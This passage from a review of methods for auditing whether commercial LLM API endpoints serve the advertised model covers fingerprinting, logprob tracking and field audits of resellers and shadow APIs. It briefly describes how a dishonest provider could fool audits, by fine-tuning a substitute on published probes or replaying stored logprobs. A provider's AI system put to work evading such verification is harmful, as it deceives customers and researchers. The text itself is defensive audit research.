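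They report accuracy as F1, which combines precision (the share of accepted answers that really came from the model) with recall (the share of the model's answers that the classifier accepted):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The mean F1 was 0.968, which matches the results for a reduced set of 12 probes that the researchers chose separately for each model to separate it well from the others. With all 55 probes, the mean was 0.932. The 12-probe classifier for GPT-4.1 had a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.86. The test data contained 23 answers from other models for each genuine one, so this precision means that only about 0.7% of the other models' answers passed as GPT-4.1.

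The classifier classifies each answer separately. In an audit, Lin and colleagues collect 275 answers and report the share that it attributes to the advertised model. This share ranged from 89% to 99% on the developers' own endpoints, so a share of 90% can be normal.

Random strings are a much cheaper kind of probe. IRIS, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, asks for something like eight random digits or 16 random bits. There is no correct answer to remember, and models are bad at being random. One may overuse the digit 7, another may avoid repeating a digit. A classifier measures 179 features of each string, such as how often each symbol appears, which symbols follow each other and how long the runs are. It then estimates a probability P(M | y) that model M produced string y. After m strings, the auditor names the model with the highest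 total

Σ_i log P(M | y_i)

Adding the logarithms of probabilities multiplies the probabilities, so weak evidence accumulates quickly. If each string favors one model over another by 3 to 2, ten independent strings together favor it by about 58 to 1.

Among 17 commercial models, strings of eight digits identified the right one 68% of the time with one query and 98% with 32. Among six Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, strings of 16 bits identified the right one 92.7% of the time with one query and 99.8% with eight. More queries improved accuracy, but asking for longer strings did not reliably help. IRIS can also calculate in advance how many queries an audit needs. Because the method depends on randomness, repeating a query at temperature zero adds nothing.

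### Rare knowledge

A model's answers about obscure facts, including its mistakes, also make a good fingerprint. Nearly every model answers correctly when asked for the boiling point of water, so that question doesn't separate them. If a fact is too obscure, the model gives a different answer each time. Questions between these extremes work better because a model repeats the same answer, right or wrong, while other models often answer differently. *KBF* describes an audit based on such questions, for example the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, an industrial chemical.

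The auditor asks the reference model to propose facts in 15 fields, then asks it about each one again under different settings, and keeps the questions it answers consistently. The auditor can also drop questions that a small, cheap model answers in the same way. The auditor then puts the remaining questions to the reference again to measure how often it disagrees with its own earlier answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so on three of 224 questions, or 1.3%. Because three mismatches are too few to estimate the rate precisely, the auditor uses the upper end of a 99% confidence bound, about 4.4%. The suspect fails if it gives more mismatches than a 4.4% rate would plausibly produce, which here means 16 or more out of 224.

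KBF checks whether an endpoint serves one claimed model, but it does not identify the substitute. In tests with 16 commercial models, it detected the substitution in all 155 pairs where the substitute was cheaper than the claimed model or in the same price class. It raised no false alarms in 16 tests of honest endpoints or in 28 more in September 2026, though with only 44 tests the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7%. In the main experiment, the number of questions ranged from 105 to 681, and they were sent ten at a time. An audit cost $0.24 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.67 for GPT-6 Astra, not counting the preparation of the questions.

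The test is weaker when the substitute is better than the advertised model, because a stronger model gets many of the same facts right. KBF missed 13 of 85 such upgrades. Few customers would complain about an upgrade, but it could still spoil a researcher's experiment.

A related method, Incompressible Knowledge Probes (IKP), gives every model the same questions. According to *KBF*, IKP estimates a model's capacity from the facts it can recall and examines how models are related from the wrong answers they share. The capacity estimate could be useful when the substitute is missing from the auditor's library, since it might still show that a supposedly large model is small.

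### Choice of tools

Many customers now use models as agents, which act by calling tools such as a calendar or an email program. Some of these services return only the tool call, so an auditor may have little text to test. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead use the choice of tool as the fingerprint. They make a neutral request and offer the model several tools that do the same job, such as Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, in random order and with equally long descriptions. A consistent preference must therefore come mostly from the model.

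The auditor repeats this 50 times in each of 20 situations, 1,000 queries in all, and compares how often the suspect and the reference choose each tool. Suppose the reference chooses Gmail 60% of the time, Outlook 30% and Yahoo 10%, while the suspect chooses them 40%, 50% and 10% of the time. The squared differences add up to 0.2² + 0.2² + 0² = 0.08. AgentProv combines these sums over all situations and applies a permutation test to the result.

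With 36 open-weight models, AgentProv distinguished all 630 pairs and never rejected a model compared with itself. It also distinguished nine OpenAI models from each other without error. Like KBF, it is designed to check a claimed identity, but on these results, an auditor who compared an unknown endpoint with all 36 references would have ruled out all but the right one. With five repetitions per situation instead of 50, however, the test distinguished only 66% of the pairs.

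### Changes in prompts and settings

A useful fingerprint has to work even when the provider adds a hidden system prompt. Wang and colleagues tested five small models with each of three system prompts: a single space, "You are a helpful assistant.", and about 50 tokens of customer-service instructions. The weights stayed the same, so any finding that the model had changed was a false positive. Across the 15 cases, Model Equality Testing produced ten false positives, the rank-based test eight, a version of LLMmap adapted to test for differences three, and AgentProv one.

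The researchers behind *KBF* compared several methods on larger commercial models. They first tested honest endpoints under plain conditions. For five of the models, they then tried six combinations of role prompt, temperature and added documents:

| Method | False alarms, plain conditions | False alarms, six setups | Missed substitutions, six setups |
|---|---|---|---|
| KBF | 0 of 16 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 60 |
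| LLMmap | 5 of 16 | 19 of 30 | 14 of 60 |
| IRIS | 4 of 16 | 6 of 30 | 12 of 60 |
| Model Equality Testing | 1 of 16 | 29 of 30 | 0 of 60 |
| GateScope | 0 of 12 | not tested | not tested |

LLMmap did far worse here than in the controlled test in the shadow API study, perhaps partly because its network had never been trained on these 16 models. If it identifies such models correctly 81% of the time, it should make about three errors in 16, and five is not much worse. In the shadow API study, the researchers trained a fingerprint database with an updated list of models. The results may also reflect the fact that the KBF team ran this comparison and had to adapt some of the rival methods to give a yes-or-no answer. Still, 19 false alarms in 30 are too many to blame on such details. Here too, an auditor should first measure the error rate on honest endpoints, using realistic system prompts.

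### Missing models and close relatives

Some fingerprint in the library is always the nearest, even when the right model isn't there, so the auditor needs a rule for answering "none of these". Pasquini and colleagues added a second classifier to decide this, and it was right about 82% of the time. GateScope's classifiers can all return "none of these", and they did not mistake any of five new models for a known one, though five is a small sample. IRIS does not name the substitute if no known model fits the strings well enough.

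In the shadow API study, OpenAI's own GPT-5 endpoint was at an average distance of 13.1 from its stored signature. Two shadow endpoints sold as GPT-5 were closest to GLM-4-9B, but at distances of 20.9 and 23.5. This is decent evidence that they were not behaving like GPT-5, but weaker evidence that they were running GLM-4-9B, because a model outside the library might have matched better. No single cutoff for a good match works for every model, since even the official GPT-4o-mini endpoint was at a distance of 20.0 from its own signature.

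Identification methods also often confuse closely related models. LLMmap was least accurate on Llama-3-70B, at about 85%, mainly because it confused the model with fine-tuned versions such as Smaug-Llama-3-70B. In their tests of commercial models, Zhang and colleagues set aside 54 of 272 pairs because the strings were too hard to tell apart. Many of these pairs were related models, such as those in the GPT-4 family, while others included models whose outputs were not very distinctive. The results for the six Qwen3 models suggest that differences in size are easier to detect.

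If a substitute is a fine-tuned model that the auditor hasn't enrolled, the best match may well be its base model, so the auditor might identify the right model family but not the specific product. AgentProv's results for the Hermes models suggest this. Their developer applied the same fine-tuning recipe to three base models, and each Hermes model's tool choices stayed closer to those of its base than to those of the other Hermes models.

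Fingerprints that tolerate small changes also tend to miss quantization. KBF flagged none of nine endpoints that served quantized versions of GLM-4.7 or DeepSeek-V3.2. This helps an auditor who is only looking for a different model, since a flag is unlikely to result from quantization. A more sensitive question-by-question comparison did distinguish three of the five GLM-4.7 providers from the reference.

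### What a match proves

In their shadow API study, Zhang and colleagues write that a match "supports but does not prove backend identity". They call a model claim deceptive only when an endpoint sold under one name matches a specific other model, and even then they draw no conclusion about the operator's intent. Their caution seems right. A match narrows down the explanations, because an overloaded server or a changed temperature would not normally make one model's answers resemble another's. But the table above shows that this sometimes happens, and the auditor still hasn't seen the weights.

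A match with the advertised model is also limited evidence, because a provider can train a substitute to imitate it. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on the tool choices of the 7-billion-parameter version. AgentProv could no longer distinguish the two on the 48 situations used for training (p = 1.00), but it still could on 12 new ones (p = 0.013). Publishing all the probes therefore lets a dishonest provider train on them, and a match on fresh, private probes is considerably stronger evidence.

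## How much more do token probabilities reveal?

A sampled answer shows an auditor only which token the software drew at each position. A logprob shows how likely that token was, and many APIs that return logprobs also list the most likely alternatives. This extra information makes small changes much easier to detect.

Suppose that a change to the weights lowers the probability of "blue" after "The sky was" from 60% to 58%. An auditor who sees only text would need about 4,700 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the change by counting how often "blue" appears. With logprobs, the auditor would see the value for "blue" fall from −0.51 to −0.54. One request would be enough if identical requests always returned identical logprobs, but they don't, so the auditor has to separate real changes from ordinary variation.

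### Why an unchanged model returns different numbers

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, the result rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A language model does an enormous number of additions for every token, and small differences in rounding affect the logprobs.

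The order of addition varies mainly because the batch size varies. The batch size is the number of requests the server processes together, which depends on how busy the server is. When it changes, the small graphics processor (GPU) programs that do the arithmetic may add numbers in a different order. These programs are called kernels and are unrelated to the Hamming kernel. A customer's logprobs therefore depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines, showed that a more common explanation, that a GPU's many cores finish their work in an unpredictable sequence, is mostly wrong. If a GPU repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times, the results are identical to the last bit.

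Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different answers. The answers were all identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When Thinking Machines used kernels that add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, these kernels increased the time to answer 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42.

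### Which settings leave a trace

If rounding depends on the setup, logprobs should also carry traces of the hardware and software. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) ran open-weight models on rented Nvidia GPUs and compared their logprobs and, in some tests, their internal values. Repeated runs usually matched to the last bit when they used the same type of GPU, software, quantization, batch size and division of work among GPUs. The exceptions were some models quantized to integer formats, whose kernels add numbers in whatever order they arrive.

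Changing one setting at a time gave these results:

| What changed | Did the outputs change? |
|---|---|
| Quantization format or numerical precision | Yes, with the largest effect |
| Method of computing attention (the step that relates tokens to each other) | Yes |
| Type of GPU | Yes |
| Number of requests in the batch | Usually |
| Splitting each layer of the model across GPUs | Yes |
| Major update of the GPU software (CUDA 11.8 to 12.1) | Yes, by 1–5% in internal values |
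| Minor update of the GPU software (CUDA 12.8 to 12.9) | No |
| Text of the other requests in the batch | No |
| Putting whole layers on different GPUs | No |
| Another card of the same type, at another cloud company | No |

This should help detect quantization, which text-based tests often miss. Cai and colleagues also argue that logprobs are sensitive enough to reveal it. But Cankaya gives only a rough ranking of effects, and Cai and colleagues' logprob experiment compared honest setups that used different software packages and two types of GPU. Neither work measured how often a logprob test would detect a quantized endpoint.

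The table also shows why a reference copy can mislead. If the auditor's copy runs on an A100 and an honest provider uses H100s, their logprobs will differ. Cankaya found that the effects of separate settings roughly add up, so several innocent differences could look like a single large one. Comparing an endpoint's logprobs with its own earlier ones avoids much of this problem, because the provider's setup usually stays the same from day to day.

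### Logprob tracking

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a very cheap test on this idea. The auditor sends the single letter "x", asks for one token of output, and records the logprobs of the most likely first tokens. After repeating this several times, the auditor averages the logprobs of each token, and later collects a second set in the same way. The test statistic is the average distance between the two sets of averages:

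S = (1/n) Σ_i |ā_i − b̄_i|

Here n is the number of different tokens that appear in either set, and ā_i and b̄_i are the average logprobs of token i in the first and second sets. APIs return only the top few tokens, so a token near the cutoff may be missing from some responses. The auditor then uses the lowest logprob returned in that response, since the missing token's logprob can't be higher.

Suppose the API returns two tokens, and the auditor sends three requests in March and three in June:

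| Request | "Hello" | "It" |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | −0.50 | −1.20 |
| March 2 | −0.52 | −1.18 |
| March 3 | −0.51 | −1.22 |
| **March average** | **−0.51** | **−1.20** |
| June 1 | −0.56 | −1.10 |
| June 2 | −0.55 | −1.12 |
| June 3 | −0.57 | −1.11 |
| **June average** | **−0.56** | **−1.11** |

The averages differ by 0.05 for "Hello" and 0.09 for "It", so S is 0.07. A permutation test then shuffles the six responses between March and June. Of the 20 possible splits, only the real one and the one that swaps the two months give an S as high as 0.07, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. The values from the two months don't overlap, but with three requests each the p-value can't fall below 0.10. With ten requests each there are 184,756 splits, so the p-value can fall far lower.

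To measure how small a change the method can detect, the researchers created TinyChange, the benchmark they later extended to test B3IT, the border-input method. They made 58 altered versions of each of five open-weight models, which ranged from 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters. The slightest fine-tuning was one training step on one conversation. They mixed the test prompts with other traffic to imitate a busy server and compared ten responses per prompt from each altered version with ten from the original.

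The table gives the results as AUC, the same accuracy measure used for B3IT, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The costs assume $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens.

| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions from MMLU | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

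Logprob tracking's lead over the algebra questions is small and the intervals overlap, but it costs far less. The $0.14 a year pays for one request an hour, so collecting ten new responses takes ten hours. Sending ten requests every hour would cost about $1.40 a year. Logprob tracking was also more sensitive to deleted weights. It reached an AUC of 0.9 when about one weight in 1,000 was missing, while the algebra questions needed one in 16 and Model Equality Testing needed half.

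All three methods performed poorly on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. One LoRA step changed the weights of the smallest Qwen model about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning did. Here too, the benchmark contained no quantized models.

Lengthening the prompt to 33 tokens raised the AUC by only about 0.01. Much longer prompts might reduce the noise, since in Cankaya's tests the batch size didn't affect how the model processed prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. But sending 4,000 tokens every hour would cost about $105 a year, so averaging many responses to "x" is better value.

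### What an alarm means

The test is much less sensitive on commercial endpoints than these results suggest. In the laboratory, the researchers knew which model was unchanged and could measure its normal variation. They also monitored 189 commercial endpoints and found 37 suspected changes. There they didn't know when a model was unchanged, and they set a much stricter rule. They compared each set of 24 hourly responses with the next 24, and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that the probabilities of the listed tokens typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. This rule would have missed the shift of 0.07 in the example, and probably many of the small changes in TinyChange.

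An alarm also doesn't show what changed. The provider may have swapped the model, edited a hidden system prompt, bought new GPUs or updated its software, and Chauvin and colleagues don't try to distinguish these causes. They argue that providers should disclose any systematic change that affects outputs. That standard is reasonable for researchers who need reproducible results, but a regulator could hardly justify fining a company for installing a new version of CUDA.

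The pattern sometimes hints at the cause. On one endpoint run by the provider Chutes, the names of the top tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts tokens to text. But in most cases the auditor needs a follow-up test, such as a fingerprint, or evidence from the provider about its setup.

Like B3IT, logprob tracking cannot detect a substitution made before the first measurement. It can also miss a provider making answers shorter at busy times, since this need not affect the first token. A provider could also recognize the prompt "x" and return stored logprobs, although the auditor could counter this with longer and more varied prompts.

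### Calculating probabilities from returned text

An auditor with a copy of an open-weight model can calculate token probabilities even if the endpoint returns only text. This works like the rank-based test, except that the auditor records each token's probability instead of its rank. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses these probabilities to look for partial substitution. The test relies on the fact that an honest but unusual temperature or system prompt shifts all the answers in a batch, while partial substitution adds a few answers that look odd next to the rest.

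The test first measures how surprising each answer is. The surprisal of a token is its logprob with the sign reversed, so unlikely tokens have high values. At each position t, the copy also gives the average surprisal H_t and variance σ_t² that its own answers would have. With s_t as the surprisal of the token actually returned, the score of an answer is

z = Σ_t (s_t − H_t) / √(Σ_t σ_t²)

Suppose an answer has 30 tokens, and at every position the copy gives three options with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A typical answer contains the most likely option 18 times, the second 9 times and the least likely 3 times, and its z is 0. If seven of the most likely tokens are replaced by the least likely ones, z rises to 4.1.

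The auditor then adjusts for legitimate differences in settings. The software tries every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01, recalculates the scores at each one, and keeps the temperature that brings their sum closest to zero. It then counts the answers with a z above 3.

To decide how many are too many, the auditor generates honest answers with the local copy under 16 to 19 plausible configurations, including different temperatures, system prompts and penalties for repeating words. For each configuration, the auditor finds the count that honest batches exceed at most 5% of the time, then uses the highest of these counts as the threshold. In the main tests, the threshold was between 5 and 8 answers out of 200.

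Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 ordinary endpoints for Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. With 200 requests per audit, the highest false positive rate on any of them was 6.9%. They then simulated providers that answered some of the requests with another model. These are the shares of dishonest Qwen3.8-27B endpoints that the test caught with 200 requests, when the substitute answered 5%, 10% or 25% of them:

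| Substitute | Up to 30 tokens: 5% / 10% / 25% | Up to 400 tokens: 5% / 10% / 25% |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 76% / 100% / 100% | 94% / 100% / 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 29% / 83% / 100% | 69% / 99% / 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23% / 73% / 98% | 74% / 100% / 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from an outside provider | 9% / 33% / 73% | 19% / 69% / 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from its developer | 11% / 42% / 78% | 0% / 0% / 7% |

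For Gemma, the test caught at least 89% of the endpoints that replaced 10% of the answers. The rank-based test and Model Equality Testing, once adapted to tolerate the same range of honest settings, caught none of the main substitutes at that rate on short answers.

These results are strong, with one serious exception in the last row of the table, where the substitute is the previous release of the same model. The test almost never detected that substitute in long answers. It did much better when an outside provider served the same older release, so the result depends heavily on how the provider runs the substitute. The simulation may also slightly overstate the test's performance, because the researchers generated the genuine share of each batch on their own computers with known settings. An auditor wouldn't know the settings a real provider used for its genuine answers.

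The choice of plausible configurations matters too. When the researchers left out repetition penalties, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits with short answers. It flagged another endpoint, which openly added its own system prompt, in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. But endpoints that served 4-bit weights almost always passed on short answers. *API-TAIL* can therefore detect foreign answers but is poor at detecting quantization.

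The auditor's own copy gives the probability of every token in the vocabulary, while many APIs return logprobs for at most the 20 most likely tokens. When Mei and colleagues restricted the calculation to those 20, the share of endpoints caught in the 69% case above fell to 8%. The test detects a substitute mostly through tokens to which the genuine model assigns a very low probability, and these are rarely in the top 20. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one GPU.

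### Who still returns logprobs

In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues sent a test request to all 813 endpoints listed on OpenRouter. Of the 710 that answered, 164 (23%) returned logprobs on request. These included all the available models from xAI, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series, and many open-weight models.

Access can also change without much warning. On 24 September 2025, within an hour, OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. This would raise the cost of hourly tracking from $0.14 to about $1.70 a year, which is still trivial. But a provider can just as easily switch logprobs off.

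For newer OpenAI models, access to logprobs depends on the reasoning setting. As of late November 2026, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* told customers to remove requests for logprobs unless they set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that setting. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so an auditor cannot use logprobs to check them. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* traced the restriction back to o1-preview, the company's first reasoning model.

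Even a permitted request may fail. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer reported that requests to GPT-5.2 had worked until a few days earlier but now returned server errors. A second developer could get the logprob of the chosen token from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but got an error when asking for two or more of the most likely tokens. GPT-5.4 later returned the top 20, while GPT-5.4-mini still failed. An auditor who relies on logprobs would have gaps in the record for reasons unrelated to substitution.

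A refusal to return logprobs is not evidence of cheating, because providers have legitimate reasons to be cautious about sharing them. Researchers have used logprobs to reconstruct hidden prompts and to work out details of a closed model's design. Cai and colleagues note that several large providers removed or restricted a related feature after researchers showed that it could expose a model's full probabilities.

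Token probabilities also matter less for detecting changes than they used to. On the extended version of TinyChange, B3IT came close to logprob tracking with text alone, and its 15 requests an hour cost little more than ten requests an hour with logprobs. Its main disadvantage is the search for border inputs, which does not always succeed. Chauvin and colleagues found that border inputs for one model are hardly more likely than other prompts to work on a different model. After a real substitution, the auditor would therefore probably have to search again, whereas an auditor with logprobs can keep sending "x".

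## What have audits of commercial endpoints found?

Since 2024, researchers have tested several hundred commercial endpoints. They have found that many behave differently from the genuine model and that a few probably serve another one. A mismatch between an endpoint's outputs and the reference is not enough to show substitution, because a software update or a hidden system prompt can cause one as well as a swapped model. Showing substitution requires evidence that points to another model, such as answers that match that model's fingerprint, or a lack of skills that the named model has under any reasonable settings.

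### Hosts of open-weight models

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied Model Equality Testing to 31 endpoints for four Llama models at nine providers, and flagged 11. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, as did three of Amazon's, two of Groq's, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. Each test had a false positive rate of 1%, and an endpoint failed only if at least half of ten repeated tests rejected it, so chance is very unlikely to explain 11 failures. The audit may have missed others, because programming and instruction prompts exposed more failures than Wikipedia passages did, but the researchers used them only on the two smaller models.

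Some differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the reference as GPT-3.5 Turbo is. The answers suggest that the endpoint sampled at a lower temperature than the customer requested, which is a simpler explanation than a swapped model. When the prompt was a passage about a book of film interviews, all three Perplexity answers the researchers printed gave the publisher as St. Martin's Press and the year as 1988, while the reference gave different details each time. A lower temperature would make the answers repetitive in this way and cause the endpoint to fail the test.

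One of the three researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose four endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and states that nobody shared the results with any provider before publication. The connection is a weak reason to doubt the findings, because the researchers applied the same rule to every provider, and Azure, Deepinfra and Anyscale also passed every test. But Together's passing results don't show that it served full-precision models, since it openly used quantization and the test often misses 8-bit versions.

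Chauvin and colleagues tracked the logprobs of 189 endpoints at ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of the changes affected open-weight models. This is partly because most of the endpoints served such models, but changes were also more frequent at the seven providers that mainly host them. Those providers had 34 changes in 31.5 endpoint-years of monitoring, or 1.1 per endpoint per year, compared with three in 11.3 endpoint-years, or 0.3 per endpoint per year, at Azure, OpenAI and xAI combined. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none.

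After noticing some changes early on, the researchers asked several providers about them. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The causes of the 37 changes therefore remain unknown.

Detectable differences between hosts of the same model seem to be normal. Zhang and colleagues used IRIS, their random-string test, to compare OpenRouter providers that offered the same open-weight model, and could tell 14 of 15 pairs apart. They attribute this to quantization and differences in low-level software. If an auditor treated every detectable difference as a breach of promise, almost every provider would be in breach. The result also doesn't show which provider in a pair was further from the developer's weights.

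*Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 endpoints for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b with a full-precision endpoint run by the chip maker Cerebras. It scored each endpoint's similarity to the Cerebras endpoint out of 100. The 13 full-precision endpoints averaged 99.7. The other six, which used 8-bit numbers or had labels such as "Turbo" or "Fast", averaged 92.1. On average, these six also scored 5.5 points lower on a mathematics benchmark and 9 points lower on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems.

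The providers had themselves labeled these endpoints as quantized, although the researchers present this as detection of undisclosed quantization. The result shows that the score can separate quantized endpoints from the rest, but not that providers hid anything. The numbers also warrant some caution because the gap between the best and worst endpoints on AIME is given as 9.5 points in one place and 12.5 in another, and the reliability of the reference depends on Cerebras's own setup.

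### Azure's low score on gpt-oss-120b

An earlier comparison of the same model found a gap between hosts that had an innocent explanation. In August 2025, shortly after OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ran AIME 2025 on it at various hosts, with reasoning effort set to high. The best hosts scored about 93%, and Microsoft's Azure scored 80%.

A Microsoft engineer explained that Azure had been running an old version of vLLM, an open-source program for serving models. The old version ignored the reasoning-effort setting and handled every request at medium effort. Microsoft then updated the software.

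From the outside, the mistake looked exactly like a provider quietly reducing reasoning to save money. The 13-point gap was also larger than the 9-point average that *Token Arena* found for quantized endpoints. Even a very low benchmark score is therefore poor evidence of substitution until someone has ruled out such mistakes.

How an auditor runs a benchmark matters even more. The best gpt-oss-120b endpoint in *Token Arena* scored 51% on AIME 2025, while the best hosts in August 2025 scored 93% on the same benchmark. The most likely reason is that the two comparisons ran the model at different reasoning efforts. A customer who compared a provider's score from one source with a reference score from the other would see a large difference that the provider didn't cause.

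### Shadow APIs

The best-known evidence of substitution comes from shadow APIs. Zhang and colleagues examined 2,113 papers with public code from ICLR 2024 and ACL 2024. They found 92 projects that called language model APIs, 21 of which used at least one shadow API. They searched GitHub for the same web addresses and eventually found 17 shadow APIs in 187 papers, 116 of which had been accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services.

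Between September and December 2025, the researchers tested three popular services, which they call A, E and H, with eight models each. The fingerprinting tool LLMmap named the wrong model for 11 of the 24 endpoints, or 45.83%. Another three matched the right model but were unusually far from its fingerprint. These are the 11 failures:

| Sold as | Closest match | Shadow API |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | A, E |
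| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | H |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma-2-9B | H |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | A, H |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | A |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | A |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | H |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | A, E |

In four of the 11 cases, the closest match was a larger or newer model from the same developer, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A reseller would be unlikely to save money that way, and fingerprinting tools often confuse closely related models, so the results don't prove that all 11 cases involved a cheap model sold as an expensive one.

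LLMmap's most striking result, matching two "GPT-5" endpoints to GLM-4-9B, is also doubtful. On AIME 2025, those endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below OpenAI's own. A model with 9 billion parameters could hardly come that close to GPT-5 on competition mathematics, so the researchers' suggestion that a substitute may perform about as well as the claimed model on standard tasks is hard to believe here. Either LLMmap was wrong, or the services sent the mathematics problems to a much stronger model than the one that answered the fingerprinting questions.

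The evidence of substitution is stronger where the fingerprint and the benchmark scores agree. Service A's DeepSeek-Reasoner had a fingerprint resembling that of DeepSeek-Chat, which answers without the long reasoning, and it scored 38.89 points below the official model on AIME. Service H's GPT-4o-mini had a fingerprint resembling that of Qwen2.5-7B and also did much worse on AIME.

The researchers separately tested whether Qwen2.5-7B could pass for GPT-4o-mini. It scored 42.93% on GPQA's science questions, almost the same as the official GPT-4o-mini's 44.61%, but only 3.33% on AIME, where GPT-4o-mini scored 14.44%. A customer who checked the endpoint with GPQA alone would probably not have noticed a difference.

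Some of the 11 failures may be false alarms. In the KBF team's comparison, LLMmap wrongly flagged 5 of 16 honest endpoints, a rate that would produce seven or eight failures among 24 honest endpoints. But in this audit LLMmap correctly named all eight official endpoints, which would have had only about a 5% chance of happening if its error rate were 5 in 16. Its false-alarm rate for shadow APIs is probably between the rates in these two tests, because a reseller may add its own system prompt, which the official endpoints don't have.

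### Right fingerprint, wrong answers

An endpoint can match the right model's fingerprint and still perform poorly. All three services' Gemini 2.5 Flash endpoints matched, but their accuracy on MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams, averaged about 37%, compared with 83.82% for Google's own endpoint. On a legal benchmark, they scored 40 to 43 points below Google's endpoint.

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the services ran the genuine model with its reasoning switched off or sharply reduced. But in their own tests on AIME problems, Model Equality Testing could not distinguish any of the three endpoints from Google's. This fits the conjecture poorly, because lost reasoning should show up most clearly in competition mathematics.

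The similarity of the three failures is a better clue. The drops on MedQA were all between 46.5 and 47.2 points, and each service agreed with the official endpoint on just under 50% of the questions. Three resellers cheating independently would be unlikely to get such similar results. A shared supplier could explain the similarity. So could a fault in shared software, since 11 of the 17 shadow APIs were built on open-source programs for reselling API access, mostly the same two. The services may also have all mishandled something in the test requests. The researchers acknowledge that performance figures alone cannot establish the cause.

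Whatever the cause, these differences could seriously mislead researchers. On one type of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training), the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness, while the shadow versions scored about 0.67. A safety researcher using any of these services would have thought Google's model was considerably safer than it was.

### Gateways and other resellers

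Lin and colleagues used GateScope to test ten commercial gateways, whose names they withheld. The classifier recognized 97% of the answers from OpenAI's own GPT-5 endpoint as GPT-5. Of the nine gateways that offered the model, five scored 89% or more, one scored 71%, and the other three scored 48%, 35% and 13%.

A score of 13% means the classifier recognized only 36 of 275 answers. It attributed many "GPT-5" answers from several gateways to models outside the GPT-5 family, which is stronger evidence of substitution than a low score alone. But the researchers don't name those models, and nobody has published a test of how hidden system prompts affect GateScope's results. The 13% also doesn't estimate how often the gateway used the real GPT-5, because changed settings could make genuine answers unrecognizable.

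A separate memory test supports the suspicion about one gateway. In a 25-turn conversation, the researchers gave the model an identity and a preference, changed the preference halfway through, and asked about both at the end. The official GPT-4o got both questions right in all five runs. The gateway's "GPT-4o" got one right once and the other twice, and the classifier recognized only 62% of that endpoint's ordinary answers. A weaker model would explain both results. A gateway that dropped the early part of the conversation and changed its settings in some other way would also explain them, but that requires two faults instead of one.

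*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the most recent field study, covers 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. The researchers chose questions that the genuine models nearly always answer correctly and cheaper models often get wrong. They sent each question five times to every reseller and to the official APIs. Nine of the 20 resellers scored significantly differently from the official API on at least one model. At the worst reseller, the model sold as Opus 5 answered 41% of the questions correctly, while Anthropic's own endpoint answered all of them correctly.

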